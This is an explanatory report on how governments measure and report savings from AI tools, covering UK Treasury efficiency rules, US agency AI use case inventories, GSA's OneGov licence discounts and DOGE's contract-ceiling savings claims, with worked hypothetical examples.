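# Designing honest public evaluations of government AI deployments

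## What a government saving is and how it is measured

Government offices now use artificial intelligence to draft letters, summarise documents, sort applications, answer questions from the public and flag payments that look fraudulent. Many of them publish a figure for the hours or money the system saves. Evaluation covers far more than savings. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on the subject, defines it as a systematic assessment of a programme's design, implementation and outcomes, including who gained, who lost and whether the result was worth the cost.

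In a hypothetical office of 100 caseworkers, managers announce that a new AI drafting tool saves each worker 20 minutes a day. Over 220 working days, that comes to 73 hours per person, or close to two working weeks. Across the office, it comes to 7,333 hours, which at £30 an hour lets the managers claim savings of £220,000 a year in a press release. Computer Weekly reported that the British government announced about the same time saving per person after a trial of such tools with 20,000 civil servants.

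The public is £220,000 better off only if several things are true. The 20-minute saving has to be real. If it came from a survey, it is a self-reported time saving, which is the users' own estimate of how much longer the work would have taken without the tool. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, an article on research at the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that people are very poor at reporting their own use of time, and that some studies did not let users answer that a task had taken longer. The letters also have to be as good as before, the workers have to do something useful with the time, and the tool has to cost less than that time is worth. Finally, the improvement has to come from the tool, but it could also have come from the new letter templates that the office introduced the same month.

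### Compared with what

A saving is the difference between what an office would have spent, in money or staff time, without the AI system and what it spent with it. Nobody can observe the first figure, called the counterfactual, because the office did buy the system. Officials therefore use a baseline in its place, such as last year's spending, the minutes a letter used to take, a forecast, or a price in a contract.

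British departments normally take the situation at the start of the project as their baseline. That works when nothing else would have changed, but often part of the improvement would have happened anyway. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's official guidance on weighing up spending proposals, calls this part deadweight. If the new templates alone would have saved five minutes a day, a before-and-after comparison still shows a saving of 20 minutes, although the tool is responsible for only 15 of them.

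Government benefits managers define the change a project should bring and monitor whether it happens. According to the UK government's description of the role, they do not concern themselves with why the change happened or where it came from. Only evaluators work on those questions, by trying to estimate what would have happened without the project and how much of the change to credit to it. A department can therefore track its AI benefits carefully, meet every target, and still not know whether the AI produced those benefits.

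A department may have no record of what a task cost before it introduced an AI tool. The Committee of Public Accounts' *Government services* (December 2025) put day-to-day spending by British central departments at an estimated £450 billion a year, and found that their cost information was designed for controlling total spending and covered much less of what individual activities cost. If an office doesn't know what a letter cost to produce before the tool, it can't calculate how much the tool saved.

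### Gross, net and cashable

*The Government Efficiency Framework*, the rulebook for reporting savings from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, defines a gross efficiency as the difference between what a service used to cost to run and what it costs now. The net efficiency is the gross efficiency minus the upfront investment and any other cost of making the change. In the Treasury's worked example, a department replaces an IT system in order to employ fewer people, and its saving is the reduction in its wage bill minus the investment and the running costs of the new system.

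To count as an efficiency, a saving must also maintain the service. A department that cancels a programme saves money, but the Treasury does not let it call the saving an efficiency, because the public no longer gets what the programme provided.

For an AI tool, a net saving in the sense that matters to a taxpayer is what remains after subtracting the costs of checking, rework and failure, as well as investment and running costs. HM Treasury's shorter checklist, *Government Efficiency Framework (GEF) Summary, key definitions and criteria guide*, takes a similar approach, requiring departments to calculate savings "net of costs and disbenefits". But the formula in the main rulebook has no line for errors, so finance teams using it will not be prompted to look for them.

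A cashable saving, which the Treasury calls "cash releasing", lowers spending. Time freed for other work does not. The Treasury gives the example of a team of ten who handle 100 customer queries an hour and, with a new IT system, can handle 150. If the department keeps all ten, it gets a real benefit but its budget does not change. If it instead cuts the team and continues to handle 100 queries an hour, it spends less. The outcome depends on what managers decide, not on the software.

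In the invented office, saving 20 minutes a day for each of 100 people adds up to about four and a half full-time jobs. But the time is spread across 100 people, and a manager can't cut 20 minutes from each person's salary. Some of the time will go into handling more cases, and some will be lost. Parker reports that in the institute's research on transcription tools, social workers hoped to spend the time on their clients, while some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Higher caseloads could raise productivity, but they could also wear people out until they leave, which would shrink or reverse the gain.

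### The full sum

All of this fits in one line:

Net benefit = realised benefit − purchase and running cost − rework − failure cost − risk cost

Realised benefit is the part of the gross saving that turned into lower spending or into more and better work. Rework is the time staff spend checking, correcting, discarding or redoing what the AI produced. Failure cost is the cost of errors in work that left the office. It consists of appeals, refunds, compensation, and the losses that members of the public bear themselves. Risk cost is the expected cost of failures that have not happened yet, calculated by multiplying the probability of each failure by its cost.

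Each term is the difference between the new process and the old one. Suppose the office sends 50,000 letters a year, and correcting a wrong letter after it is sent costs £60 on average, including the recipient's trouble. Suppose managers can also show that 15 of the 20 minutes went into closing extra cases.

| Per year | Old process | With the AI tool | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realised benefit (extra cases closed) | £0 | £165,000 | £165,000 |
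| Purchase and running cost | £10,000 | £40,000 | £30,000 |
| Rework (senior staff checking and returning drafts: 500 hours, then 2,000) | £15,000 | £60,000 | £45,000 |
| Failure cost (1,000 wrong letters, then 1,250) | £60,000 | £75,000 | £15,000 |
| Risk cost (a £1 million data breach: 1 chance in 500, then 1 in 100) | £2,000 | £10,000 | £8,000 |

The net benefit is £165,000 minus £98,000, or £67,000. The tool is still worth having, but its net benefit is less than a third of the figure in the press release.

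Each item should be counted only once. A bad draft counts as rework if a senior colleague catches it and as a failure if it reaches a claimant. If the caseworkers had already subtracted their own checking time from their 20-minute estimate, it must not be subtracted again, so the table deducts only other people's hours.

The risk row is the least certain. The UK government splits the cost of a risk into the damage when it strikes, the cost of correcting it, and the cost of preventing it. Money spent on prevention is certain, so it belongs with running costs. The other two need a probability, which the government acknowledges in the same guidance is often challenging and subjective to estimate, and ordinary ranges represent rare disasters poorly. Leaving the row out, as officials may be tempted to do, amounts to entering zero, which is usually a worse estimate than an uncertain one.

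The measured saving also depends on whose costs go into the table. The Treasury bars departments from claiming a saving that pushes unplanned costs onto another department or local government. That rule does not name households, whose costs count only under the general condition that outcomes must not suffer. Green Book appraisal covers all of UK society, including households and charities. An afternoon that a claimant spends on the phone getting a wrong letter corrected can therefore be left out of a departmental savings return but still count in full as a social cost. The table's failure row follows the Green Book's wider scope, so it includes such costs.

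### Why the old errors count too

Human caseworkers also send wrong letters, so a fair comparison counts errors both with and without the tool. Charging the tool with all £75,000 of failures would include the £60,000 that people were already causing. If the tool had instead cut wrong letters from 1,000 to 750, the failure row would be minus £15,000 and the net benefit would rise to £97,000.

Carrying on as before has its own costs, benefits and risks. In its appraisal rules, the UK government warns that overestimating them makes a proposal look unduly attractive and underestimating them does the reverse. It also advises against setting the existing arrangements to zero and showing only the change. That is a good reason to print the two middle columns of the table as well as the last one. A reader who sees wrong letters rise from 1,000 to 1,250, rather than just "£15,000 more in failures",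 can ask whether the 1,000 was right and who counted the letters.

Someone has to measure the old process before the tool is introduced, because the chance to do so is largely gone afterwards. Most offices know how many letters they send, but far fewer will have sampled last year's letters for mistakes.

### Two ways for the figure to go wrong

A savings figure can be accurate and still mislead, because the rule behind it requires savings and nothing else. For the invented office:

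£220,000 reported; £220,000 − £55,000 that never turned into work − £98,000 in costs = £67,000.

The 20 minutes were reported honestly, but the report is one-sided and needs the missing rows added. Similar examples are easy to find, even in HM Treasury's rulebook, which cites time savings of about 50% from Scout, an AI tool that helps reviewers analyse the paperwork of major projects. The rulebook gives no figures alongside that for the tool's cost, the time reviewers spend checking it, or what it misses.

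An invented baseline is a different fault. Here the left-hand number in the subtraction was never going to happen. The Treasury allows a department that forecast a need for 100 software licences, and negotiated the number down to 80, to claim a saving of 20. But if the office would only ever have bought 80:

100 − 80 = 20 licences saved on paper; 80 − 80 = 0 saved in fact.

Under the same Treasury guidance, an underspend doesn't count as a saving if it arises because demand fell short of the forecast or because of optimism bias in the forecast (the tendency of planners to understate costs and overstate benefits). But an outsider who sees a forecast of 100 and a bill for 80 can't tell whether officials negotiated a lower price or the forecast was too high without evidence about the forecast, and the people who hold that evidence are usually the ones claiming the saving. If the forecast is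 wrong, the saving will be wrong even when every cost is counted, including rework and failure.

### Who produces the figures, and who checks them

Departments produce most savings figures. The budget holder responsible for a saving reports it to the department's finance team, which questions it and passes it up, and the department reports to the Treasury every quarter. From the 2026–27 financial year, British departments must also disclose efficiencies in their annual reports. FRAB's *Efficiency reporting* (2025), a paper for the government's financial reporting advisers, proposed this change after a parliamentary committee recommended it. The Treasury wants departments to grade each cash-releasing saving from 0 (a basic idea with a rough figure) to 5 (a reduction that shows in actual spending). A published total without the grades mixes rough estimates with reductions that have already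 happened.

Central agencies add up savings figures from other bodies and publish the totals. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of British departments, began publishing an efficiency report in 2021. The National Audit Office's *Cabinet Office functional savings* (2023) records that the Cabinet Office reported £3.4 billion in savings that released cash for 2021–22, and £1.0 billion in savings that did not. These came from ordinary government business such as renegotiating contracts, not from AI, but the way they were checked is a useful example. The Cabinet Office had the figures audited so that, as an official told MPs in evidence published by the UK Parliament, people could feel confident the savings were real. In 2023, the government's internal auditors made 21 recommendations for improving the process.

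Vendors also promote and fund estimates of savings. Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to governments, publicises an estimate that civil servants spend around 30 minutes a day on email and that AI could cut this by over 70%, or about 21 minutes. The software company ServiceNow sponsored Robinson's *In the Blink of an AI* (2024), a think-tank report on AI and public sector productivity, though the publisher kept full editorial control. Sponsorship does not make an estimate wrong, but it does affect which estimates exist, because vendors have little reason to fund studies of the time people lose to their tools.

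Three groups check savings claims, and auditors are the most independent of them. The National Audit Office (NAO) examines public spending for Parliament, and *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) commits it to providing independent assurance over how the bodies it audits use AI. The NAO also reports the financial impact of its own work, in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). In July 2026 it asked the Treasury to add guidance on how departments should calculate and report workforce savings from digital technology (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'*).

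Evaluators estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the tool, and some of them work inside the department that bought it. In Britain a central unit, the Evaluation Task Force, pushes departments to evaluate properly and publish the results on time. Legislatures read the resulting reports and call officials in to explain them. In early 2026 Clifton-Brown, chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, complained in a letter that the government's digital roadmap was "short on detail as to precisely how and by when" the expected productivity gains would arrive.

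### Why report savings at all

Savings figures are worth keeping despite the many ways to get them wrong. Governments need them for budgeting. British departments have agreed to deliver almost £14 billion a year of efficiency gains by 2028–29, and the UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) separate doing the same work for less from stopping work, a distinction that requires some measure of both. Savings in pounds also let a finance minister compare an AI tool with a cheaper lease or a better contract, which very few other units allow. And a department that has to report a saving has to check, at least once, what the investment brought, which the Treasury gives as one of its reasons for monitoring efficiencies.

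The Treasury's rulebook warns that planned savings may be built into a department's budget, so a department that fails to deliver them risks breaching its spending limit. The budget may therefore assume the 20-minute saving before anyone checks whether it was real. A manager in that position has a strong reason to find the saving and no comparable reason to look for the wrong letters.

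## What US agencies must report about their AI systems

Every year, US federal agencies must publish a list of the ways they use AI, known as the AI use case inventory. President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress later required them by law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, sets the questions agencies must answer. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are national security systems and most basic research.

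OMB published the latest combined inventory, covering 2025, in April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses and submissions from 56 agencies. Only 41 of those agencies listed any uses individually, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The other 15 presumably had no AI to declare, or only everyday commercial tools.

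### The questions

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, which gives the instructions for that round, contains 32 fields. Twenty-three can apply to any use that an agency lists individually, depending on how far along the use is. The agency gives the use a name, a topic, a start date and a stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired). It states the problem the AI should solve, describes the output and names any vendor. Several fields cover data, privacy, security approval and code. In one free-text field, the agency describes the "expected benefits and positive outcomes" for its mission or the public.

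The other nine fields concern risk, and agencies fill them in only for deployed uses that they classify as high-impact. In eight of them, OMB asks whether the agency tested the system before deployment, assessed its impact, arranged an independent review, trained its operators, built in a fail-safe and consulted users or the public, and whether it monitors the system and offers an appeal. In the ninth, a free-text field, the agency describes the potential impacts and how it identified them.

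Here is how those fields compare with the parts of a net benefit:

| Part of the net benefit | What OMB asks | What OMB does not ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realised benefit | Expected benefits, in the agency's own words | Whether the benefits arrived |
| Purchase and running cost | The vendor's name | Any amount of money |
| Rework | Nothing | Hours spent checking and correcting |
| Failure cost | Whether people can appeal (deployed high-impact uses only) | Errors, complaints, appeals lodged or won |
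| Risk cost | Potential impacts, monitoring, fail-safe (deployed high-impact uses only) | How likely or expensive a failure is, and what the monitoring found |

OMB requires agencies to report only benefits, which don't have to be savings of time or money. An agency can write, for example, that a tool will make forms easier to understand. OMB also asks for expected benefits even if a system has been in use for years. Since 2017, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model called REACH VET to identify veterans at high risk of suicide, but the form still has no separate place to report what the model has achieved.

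OMB's reporting form has become less useful for finding out what AI systems cost. Under OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), agencies gave the identifying number of the contract for any system developed under one, and readers could look up that number in public procurement records. For 2025, OMB asked only for the vendor's name.

Agencies don't even have to answer the question about benefits for many everyday tools. OMB lists 20 common uses, including drafting documents, summarising reports, transcribing meetings and generating code, and lets agencies certify them as a group. A letter-drafting assistant used by 100 caseworkers could appear as a single line on that certificate, unless the agency judged it high-impact.

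Some of OMB's rules push agencies towards openness. Officials who are unsure whether to list a use should list it. If they can't release part of an entry, they must still publish the rest in a machine-readable file. They may not withhold an entry out of "a desire to conceal inefficiency, violations of law, or administrative error", or to avoid embarrassment. An agency whose chief AI officer waives a safeguard must publish a summary of the waiver and the reason for it. These are good rules, but they only protect information that OMB asks for, and its form has no field for error rates.

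### Results that agencies volunteer

Agencies may include results in their entries, and some do. One VA system uses records the agency already holds to partly fill in memos on veterans' exposure to toxic substances. Military Times reported VA's figures of 98.12% accuracy, more than 181,000 forms and an estimated 54,581 hours saved, or about 18 minutes a form. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026), a VA spokesman said that a memo could take 30 to 60 minutes by hand, so the saving is plausible.

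The accuracy figure is harder to interpret because it could refer to whole forms or to individual answers. If 98.12% of the forms were right, about 3,400 were wrong, and correcting them would cancel out the time saved only if each took more than 16 hours of staff time, which leaves a comfortable margin. If 98.12% of the individual answers were right, many more forms could contain a mistake. Either way, the hours saved don't account for harm to veterans whose claims go wrong because of a bad memo, and there is no matching figure for how often staff made mistakes by hand.

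VA (2025) also reported in its AI strategy that its chat assistant, VA GPT, saved about 10 hours per user per month, at a cost of $1.25. At $40 an hour, $1.25 covers about two minutes of an employee's time, so it can't include training or checking the assistant's output. Unless users had already subtracted their checking time from the 10 hours, VA was comparing a gross saving with a small part of the cost.

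Voluntary figures are also subject to selection bias, since the offices that report them may differ from those that don't. Offices have a strong reason to enter good results in the benefits field, but they can leave out bad ones and write a general statement about efficiency instead.

### Which uses count as high-impact

Under OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the nine risk questions apply to high-impact uses, in which the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on interests such as civil rights or safety. The Biden administration's definition also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3% of the inventory. In 2024, under the older labels, it counted 351, or 16.5%. Agencies downgraded 32 uses between the two years, including some that triage threats for the FBI. For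 more than half of the 32, they argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Each agency decides for itself whether its AI uses are high-impact, and the results are inconsistent. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated uses as not high-impact when the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision, whereas Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled such uses high-impact. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, says it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for one.

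The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the agency's AI inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers argued that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, but the inspector general disagreed. What counts as high-impact may change further because the government's personnel office issued a memo in August 2026 advising agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is likely not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes the memo.

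Where the risk questions do apply, agencies often leave them blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register that AI Analytics built from OMB's file, lists an established appeal process for only 16 of 445 high-impact uses. But the 445 include pilots and planned systems, for which agencies did not have to answer yet, so the Brookings figure is fairer.

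### Why nobody can compute a failure rate

The percentage of retired uses is a nearly meaningless measure of how often government AI fails. AI Analytics counted 314 retired uses, just under 9% of the 3,611 total.

Retired uses should be divided by last year's total, not this year's, because OMB defines a retired use as one that was on the agency's previous list and has since stopped. VA retired 72 uses, which is 20% of the 367 on its 2025 list but almost a third of the 227 on its 2024 list, as Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) pointed out. For the whole government, Brookings's growth rate implies about 2,130 uses in 2024, which puts the retired share at about 15%. Government Executive's lower 2024 total of 1,757 puts it at 18%.

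An agency must report a discontinued AI use as retired in its next inventory, and can leave it out of all later ones. Under the 2024 rule, agencies "must not remove" retired uses, and OMB asked for the date of retirement, a field it has since dropped.

Suppose an agency starts with 100 AI uses, adds 50 every year, and retires 20 of the original 100 every year. After three years, its list has 210 entries, made up of the 40 remaining original uses, 150 newer ones, and the 20 it has just retired. Retired uses account for just under 10% of the list. But the agency has retired 60 uses in total, which is 24% of the 250 it ever started and 60% of the original 100.

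Some projects never appear. If an office starts a pilot in February and abandons it in October, the pilot is on neither year's list. It also doesn't meet OMB's definition of retired, because it wasn't on the earlier list. Failed pilots are probably over-represented among these unlisted projects, since an agency has little reason to end a successful one within months.

A researcher could save each year's file and track individual uses from year to year. OMB makes this slightly easier by forbidding agencies to reuse the ID number of a retired use, but it also lets them delete the ID column from the public version. Brookings therefore matched uses by agency and name, and found matches for just over 1,000, or about half of the 2024 list.

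The inventory does not give the reason a project was retired, so even a complete list of retirements would not show which projects failed. A project can also end because something better replaced it or because the money ran out. VA's 2024 inventory included MARS, a tool that sorted technical incident reports to find those that might affect patient safety. VA expected manual review to become harder as more hospitals adopted its new records system and the number of reports grew. The 2025 inventory lists MARS as retired, while VA prepares to restart the rollout of the records system at 13 facilities. VA may have a better tool, or it may have gone back to reading the reports by hand.

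Often, nobody has written the reason down. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). One was SoKAT, which scanned veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. VA officials ended it in January 2023, before it went into production, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. A public evaluation should contain this kind of judgement, but VA recorded no lessons from SoKAT, although it was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but did not document the problem.

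The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, but the explanation officials gave GAO applies to whole agencies. They said the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration did not systematically collect lessons from AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four agencies agreed to change those policies.

### The case for a short form

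OMB has reasons not to ask agencies for more information. Agencies would have to answer each extra question for thousands of entries, and busy staff may respond by guessing, leaving blanks or listing fewer systems. Small agencies have the least capacity to spare, and SBA published its first inventory two months late even with the current form. Agencies may also not have the answers. Officials at all five agencies where GAO asked about buying AI found its costs hard to understand, and Army staff said buyers often budget for training a model but forget the infrastructure needed to run it.

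The 2025 round partly tests this argument, because OMB had shortened the form from 34 fields in 2024 to 23, not counting the risk questions. Reported uses rose by 69% and nine agencies reported for the first time, as expected if a shorter form brings in more entries. But a good part of the rise has a different cause. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and told FedScoop that it had started to include research projects after the reporting requirements changed.

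Agencies still left gaps after the form was shortened. Besides the gaps in the risk questions, more than half of the 2025 entries have no details on how the system was developed, and agencies left the topic blank for many others. The 2024 answers might have been just as patchy, so this does not prove that a longer form is harmless, but it makes it hard to argue that leaving out cost and error fields will get agencies to fill in the rest.

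The reporting burden also depends on who has to answer. OMB already varies its questions by stage and risk, and a fuller form could do the same. If OMB asked only for last year's cost and one measured result for each of the 1,040 deployed uses, the 41 agencies would each have to give about 50 answers on average. Many would have to leave the result field empty, but that would still be useful because readers could see which systems have no measured result.

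### Rules on savings and on technology spending

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 government-wide AI requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance as of July 2025. According to GAO's summary, agencies must, among other things, keep an AI inventory, publish an AI strategy, have a chief AI officer and follow rules on contracts. The summary doesn't list a duty to report savings from AI. Such a duty may still exist, because the summary condenses the 94 requirements into 28 lines and doesn't cover the states or anything after July 2025. In May 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would require SBA to report on its AI use every year.

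In March 2026, OMB asked for information about spending on all kinds of technology, including AI. *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (OMB, 2026; M-26-10) required the chief information officers of the largest agencies, except the Pentagon, to send OMB a monthly list of the technology contracts they had personally approved and those their deputies had approved for digital services to the public. The first report was due in May 2026 and the sixth in October, when the requirement was to expire unless OMB extended it.

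A second part of M-26-10, which has no end date, requires all agencies to ask their technology vendors for the prices they pay and their utilisation rates, meaning how much of what they bought they use. An agency could learn, for example, that it uses only 2,000 of the 10,000 AI licences it pays for. Neither part covers savings, errors or results, and the memorandum does not require agencies to publish what they collect. On request, they must share it with OMB and with the General Services Administration, the central purchasing agency, which negotiates software prices for the whole government under its OneGov programme.

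## Savings measured against list prices and contract ceilings

The General Services Administration (GSA) started OneGov in April 2025 so that federal agencies could buy common software as one customer instead of through hundreds of separate contracts. GSA negotiated prices close to zero for some AI tools. GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. By August 2026, *OneGov IT*, the programme's online catalogue, also listed Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency, xAI's Grok at 42 cents and Perplexity's research assistant at 25 cents, while Anthropic's Claude cost $1 per user.

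GSA marked the programme's first anniversary with a release titled *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*. By September 2026, total savings had reached about $1.68 billion. GSA credited roughly $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements that gave about 3.5 million federal employees access to the tools, or about $400 each.

### How GSA computes a saving

A GSA spokesperson explained the method in a statement to the trade press, which appears in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). GSA matches purchases in its transaction records to a catalogue of OneGov discounts and calculates:

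Reported saving = (commercial list price − price paid) × quantity

Where GSA has no transaction records, it adds savings reported by vendors. The spokesperson called the result "estimated cost avoidance", meaning spending that might have happened but did not. MeriTalk's *GSA Says OneGov Is Saving Hundreds of Millions* reports that GSA managers described an earlier total of $800 million in similar terms. The press releases refer simply to money saved.

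The savings formula uses the commercial list price as its baseline and assumes that agencies would have bought the same quantity at that price. That is a fair assumption for office software that an agency has used for years, but a poor one for a new AI tool that costs $1 for a whole department.

GSA has not said how it counts quantity in those deals. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, a GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the AI offers, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools. A saving of $1.4 billion would be more than $11 million per order, so GSA is presumably counting people or licences. If so, the total may include several hundred dollars for an employee who has never opened ChatGPT.

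Without OneGov, agencies might have paid far less than $400 per user. VA's figure for its own chat assistant comes to $15 per user a year. That may exclude development costs, and the commercial products may be better, but it shows that an agency had cheaper options than the list price.

### Ten thousand licences at $1

Take an agency with 10,000 staff and an AI licence that costs $300 a year on the commercial price list. During a promotion, the vendor charges $1 per person, and the agency takes a licence for everybody. GSA's formula gives:

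($300 − $1) × 10,000 = $2,990,000

Without the promotion, the agency would have bought 500 licences for the staff who needed them most. The spending it avoided is:

(500 × $300) − (10,000 × $1) = $140,000

The reported saving is 21 times as large as the reduction in spending. Most of the reported saving comes from 9,500 licences that the agency would not have bought at $300.

If the tool does $50 worth of useful work for each of those 9,500 people, the agency gains another $475,000. The agency has to measure this realised benefit and cannot calculate it from a price list.

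### After the promotion

The $1 deals for ChatGPT and Claude and the 47-cent deal for Gemini were all due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI replaced its $1 price with a 50% discount on usage until the end of 2028, with no minimum order, and waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Agencies now pay OpenAI by the token, a small chunk of text. Anthropic extended its $1 price by a month and then moved to a 40% discount on tokens (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its 47-cent price until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

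Suppose the vendor charges the invented agency half the list price in the second year, and 3,000 of the agency's 10,000 staff have come to rely on the tool.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency pays with the deal | $10,000 | $450,000 | $460,000 |
| Agency would have paid without it (500 × $300) | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Change in spending | −$140,000 | +$300,000 | +$160,000 |
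| Saving by GSA's formula | $2,990,000 | $450,000 | $3,440,000 |

Over two years the formula gives a saving of $3.44 million, but the agency spends $160,000 more than it would have without the deal. The extra spending may be worthwhile, since managers presumably kept 3,000 licences because people found them useful.

The formula makes even less sense with usage-based prices. At 50% off, every dollar an agency spends counts as a dollar saved, because the list price would have been two dollars. If GSA keeps its formula, an agency that accidentally leaves an AI agent running all weekend and doubles its monthly bill will also double its reported saving. Large unplanned bills are a realistic risk. Wilkinson cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that such costs are hard to predict because vendors do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. An analyst at the research firm Forrester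 notes that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

The agency could switch to a cheaper product, but switching also costs money. Suppose a rival offers an equally good tool for $100 instead of $150, which would save $150,000 a year on 3,000 licences. If each user loses two hours learning the new tool and rebuilding saved work, at $40 an hour, switching costs $240,000, which takes about 19 months to recover. The existing vendor can therefore charge somewhat more than its rival and keep the customer.

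Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argues in a March 2026 paper described by FedScoop that the low price makes the purchase look free of risk, while the costs of dependence and lost bargaining power come later. She also notes that federal purchasing rules include a warning to agencies about vendors that bid below cost to win initial business.

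GSA denies that OneGov locks agencies in, and the renewals lend that claim some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered large discounts with no minimum purchase, which they had little reason to do if their customers couldn't leave. But half price is still much more than $1 per agency, and neither company has said what it will charge once the current discounts end.

### What GSA's figure leaves out

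GSA thinks its savings total may be too low. Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* reports that Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, believes some agencies have used OneGov prices to negotiate discounts in their own contracts. GSA's records don't include those discounts. Smeltzer also expects OneGov prices to rise eventually but says the offers have already created significant value.

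Joint buying also spares contracting staff at dozens of agencies from negotiating separately for the same product, and it gives every agency the same security terms. GSA says agencies had been paying very different prices for identical software. If so, a standard price should help the agencies that had bargained badly.

The best argument for the $1 deals is that they let agencies try the tools first. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies wanted to test new technology before committing to a long acquisition. A trial year can be valuable if the agency keeps records. In the invented agency, a count of active users would show that 7,000 of the 10,000 licences were unused before the agency paid $150 each for them. Agencies already have to ask their vendors for utilisation rates, so the records should exist.

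GSA has not quantified any of these benefits. They might exceed $140,000 for an agency of 10,000, but they are separate from the discount, and an inflated discount is no substitute for measuring them.

### A defensible baseline for OneGov

The federal government already had stricter rules for joint purchasing. *Government-wide Category Management Key Performance Indicators* (Government-wide Category Management PMO, 2017), guidance for an earlier effort to buy common goods together, gives a baseline the lowest rating if it is a generally available list price and the highest if it is a price the government previously paid for an equivalent item. Officials also had to apply the savings rate to actual spending and report each year's savings separately from the running total.

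That guidance gives a good example of choosing a baseline honestly. Officials who set up a contract for training services found that it was 4% cheaper than earlier government contracts and up to 14% cheaper than buying on the open market. They used the 4% figure because they expected most of the new work to replace the earlier contracts.

Officials rate a savings claim from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria, and a total of 11 or more out of 15 counts as high confidence. A claim can reach 11 even if it scores only 1 for both the type of price and the volume, as long as it gets full marks for recent data, good records and regular price updates. Anyone who uses such a scale should publish the baseline score separately.

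For software that agencies already used, GSA could calculate savings by multiplying the reduction in each agency's price by the number of licences it still buys. GSA probably has the data, since it cites reviews of individual orders as evidence that agencies were paying different prices. OneGov's non-AI savings, about $280 million, are therefore probably more reliable than the $1.4 billion, although both figures are based on list prices.

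New AI tools have no previous price. The nearest equivalent is the cost of the licences each agency had bought or budgeted for before the offer, at the price it would have negotiated alone. GSA could report any users beyond those licences as people who gained access, and leave evaluators to find out what the access was worth. The accounts should also cover at least two years after the promotion ends, so that the renewal price and any switching costs appear in the same table as the discount.

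### Contract ceilings as a baseline

The Washington Technology column *GSA's OneGov deals hype billions in savings* compared the figures in GSA's early announcements to the ceilings on federal contracts, which agencies rarely reach. GSA's later totals are an improvement because they use actual orders. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending, measured savings against contract ceilings.

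DOGE published its savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which lists contracts, grants and leases that it said agencies had ended. The page does not cover machine learning, but it is relevant to AI because GAO has examined it closely and because its mistake of measuring savings against contract ceilings is easy to repeat with any large technology contract. Several of the biggest claims on the page concern IT services.

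A federal contract has a total value, which is the most that the government could spend under it, including optional extra years. The government commits, or obligates, the money in stages as it needs the work. Unlike a budget, the ceiling does not mean that anyone has set the money aside. DOGE's stated method was:

Reported saving = total potential value − amount obligated so far

Counting a contract's whole unused ceiling as savings assumes that the government was going to spend it. CBS News' *DOGE continues to say it's cutting costs* describes an extreme case, in which DOGE claimed $6.4 billion in savings from three contracts for COVID-19 testing and treatment for people without adequate insurance. The pandemic was long over, the contracts were about to expire, and about $165 million of the committed money was unspent, less than 3% of the claim. Nat Malkus, a researcher at the conservative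 American Enterprise Institute, told CBS that the government didn't need to cancel such a contract, because it could stop committing money to it.

Malkus also recalculated the savings from all the cancelled contracts as $17.8 billion, compared with the $52.2 billion DOGE was claiming. Even the $17.8 billion would become a cashable saving only if Congress took back money it had already voted to spend.

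### What the auditors found

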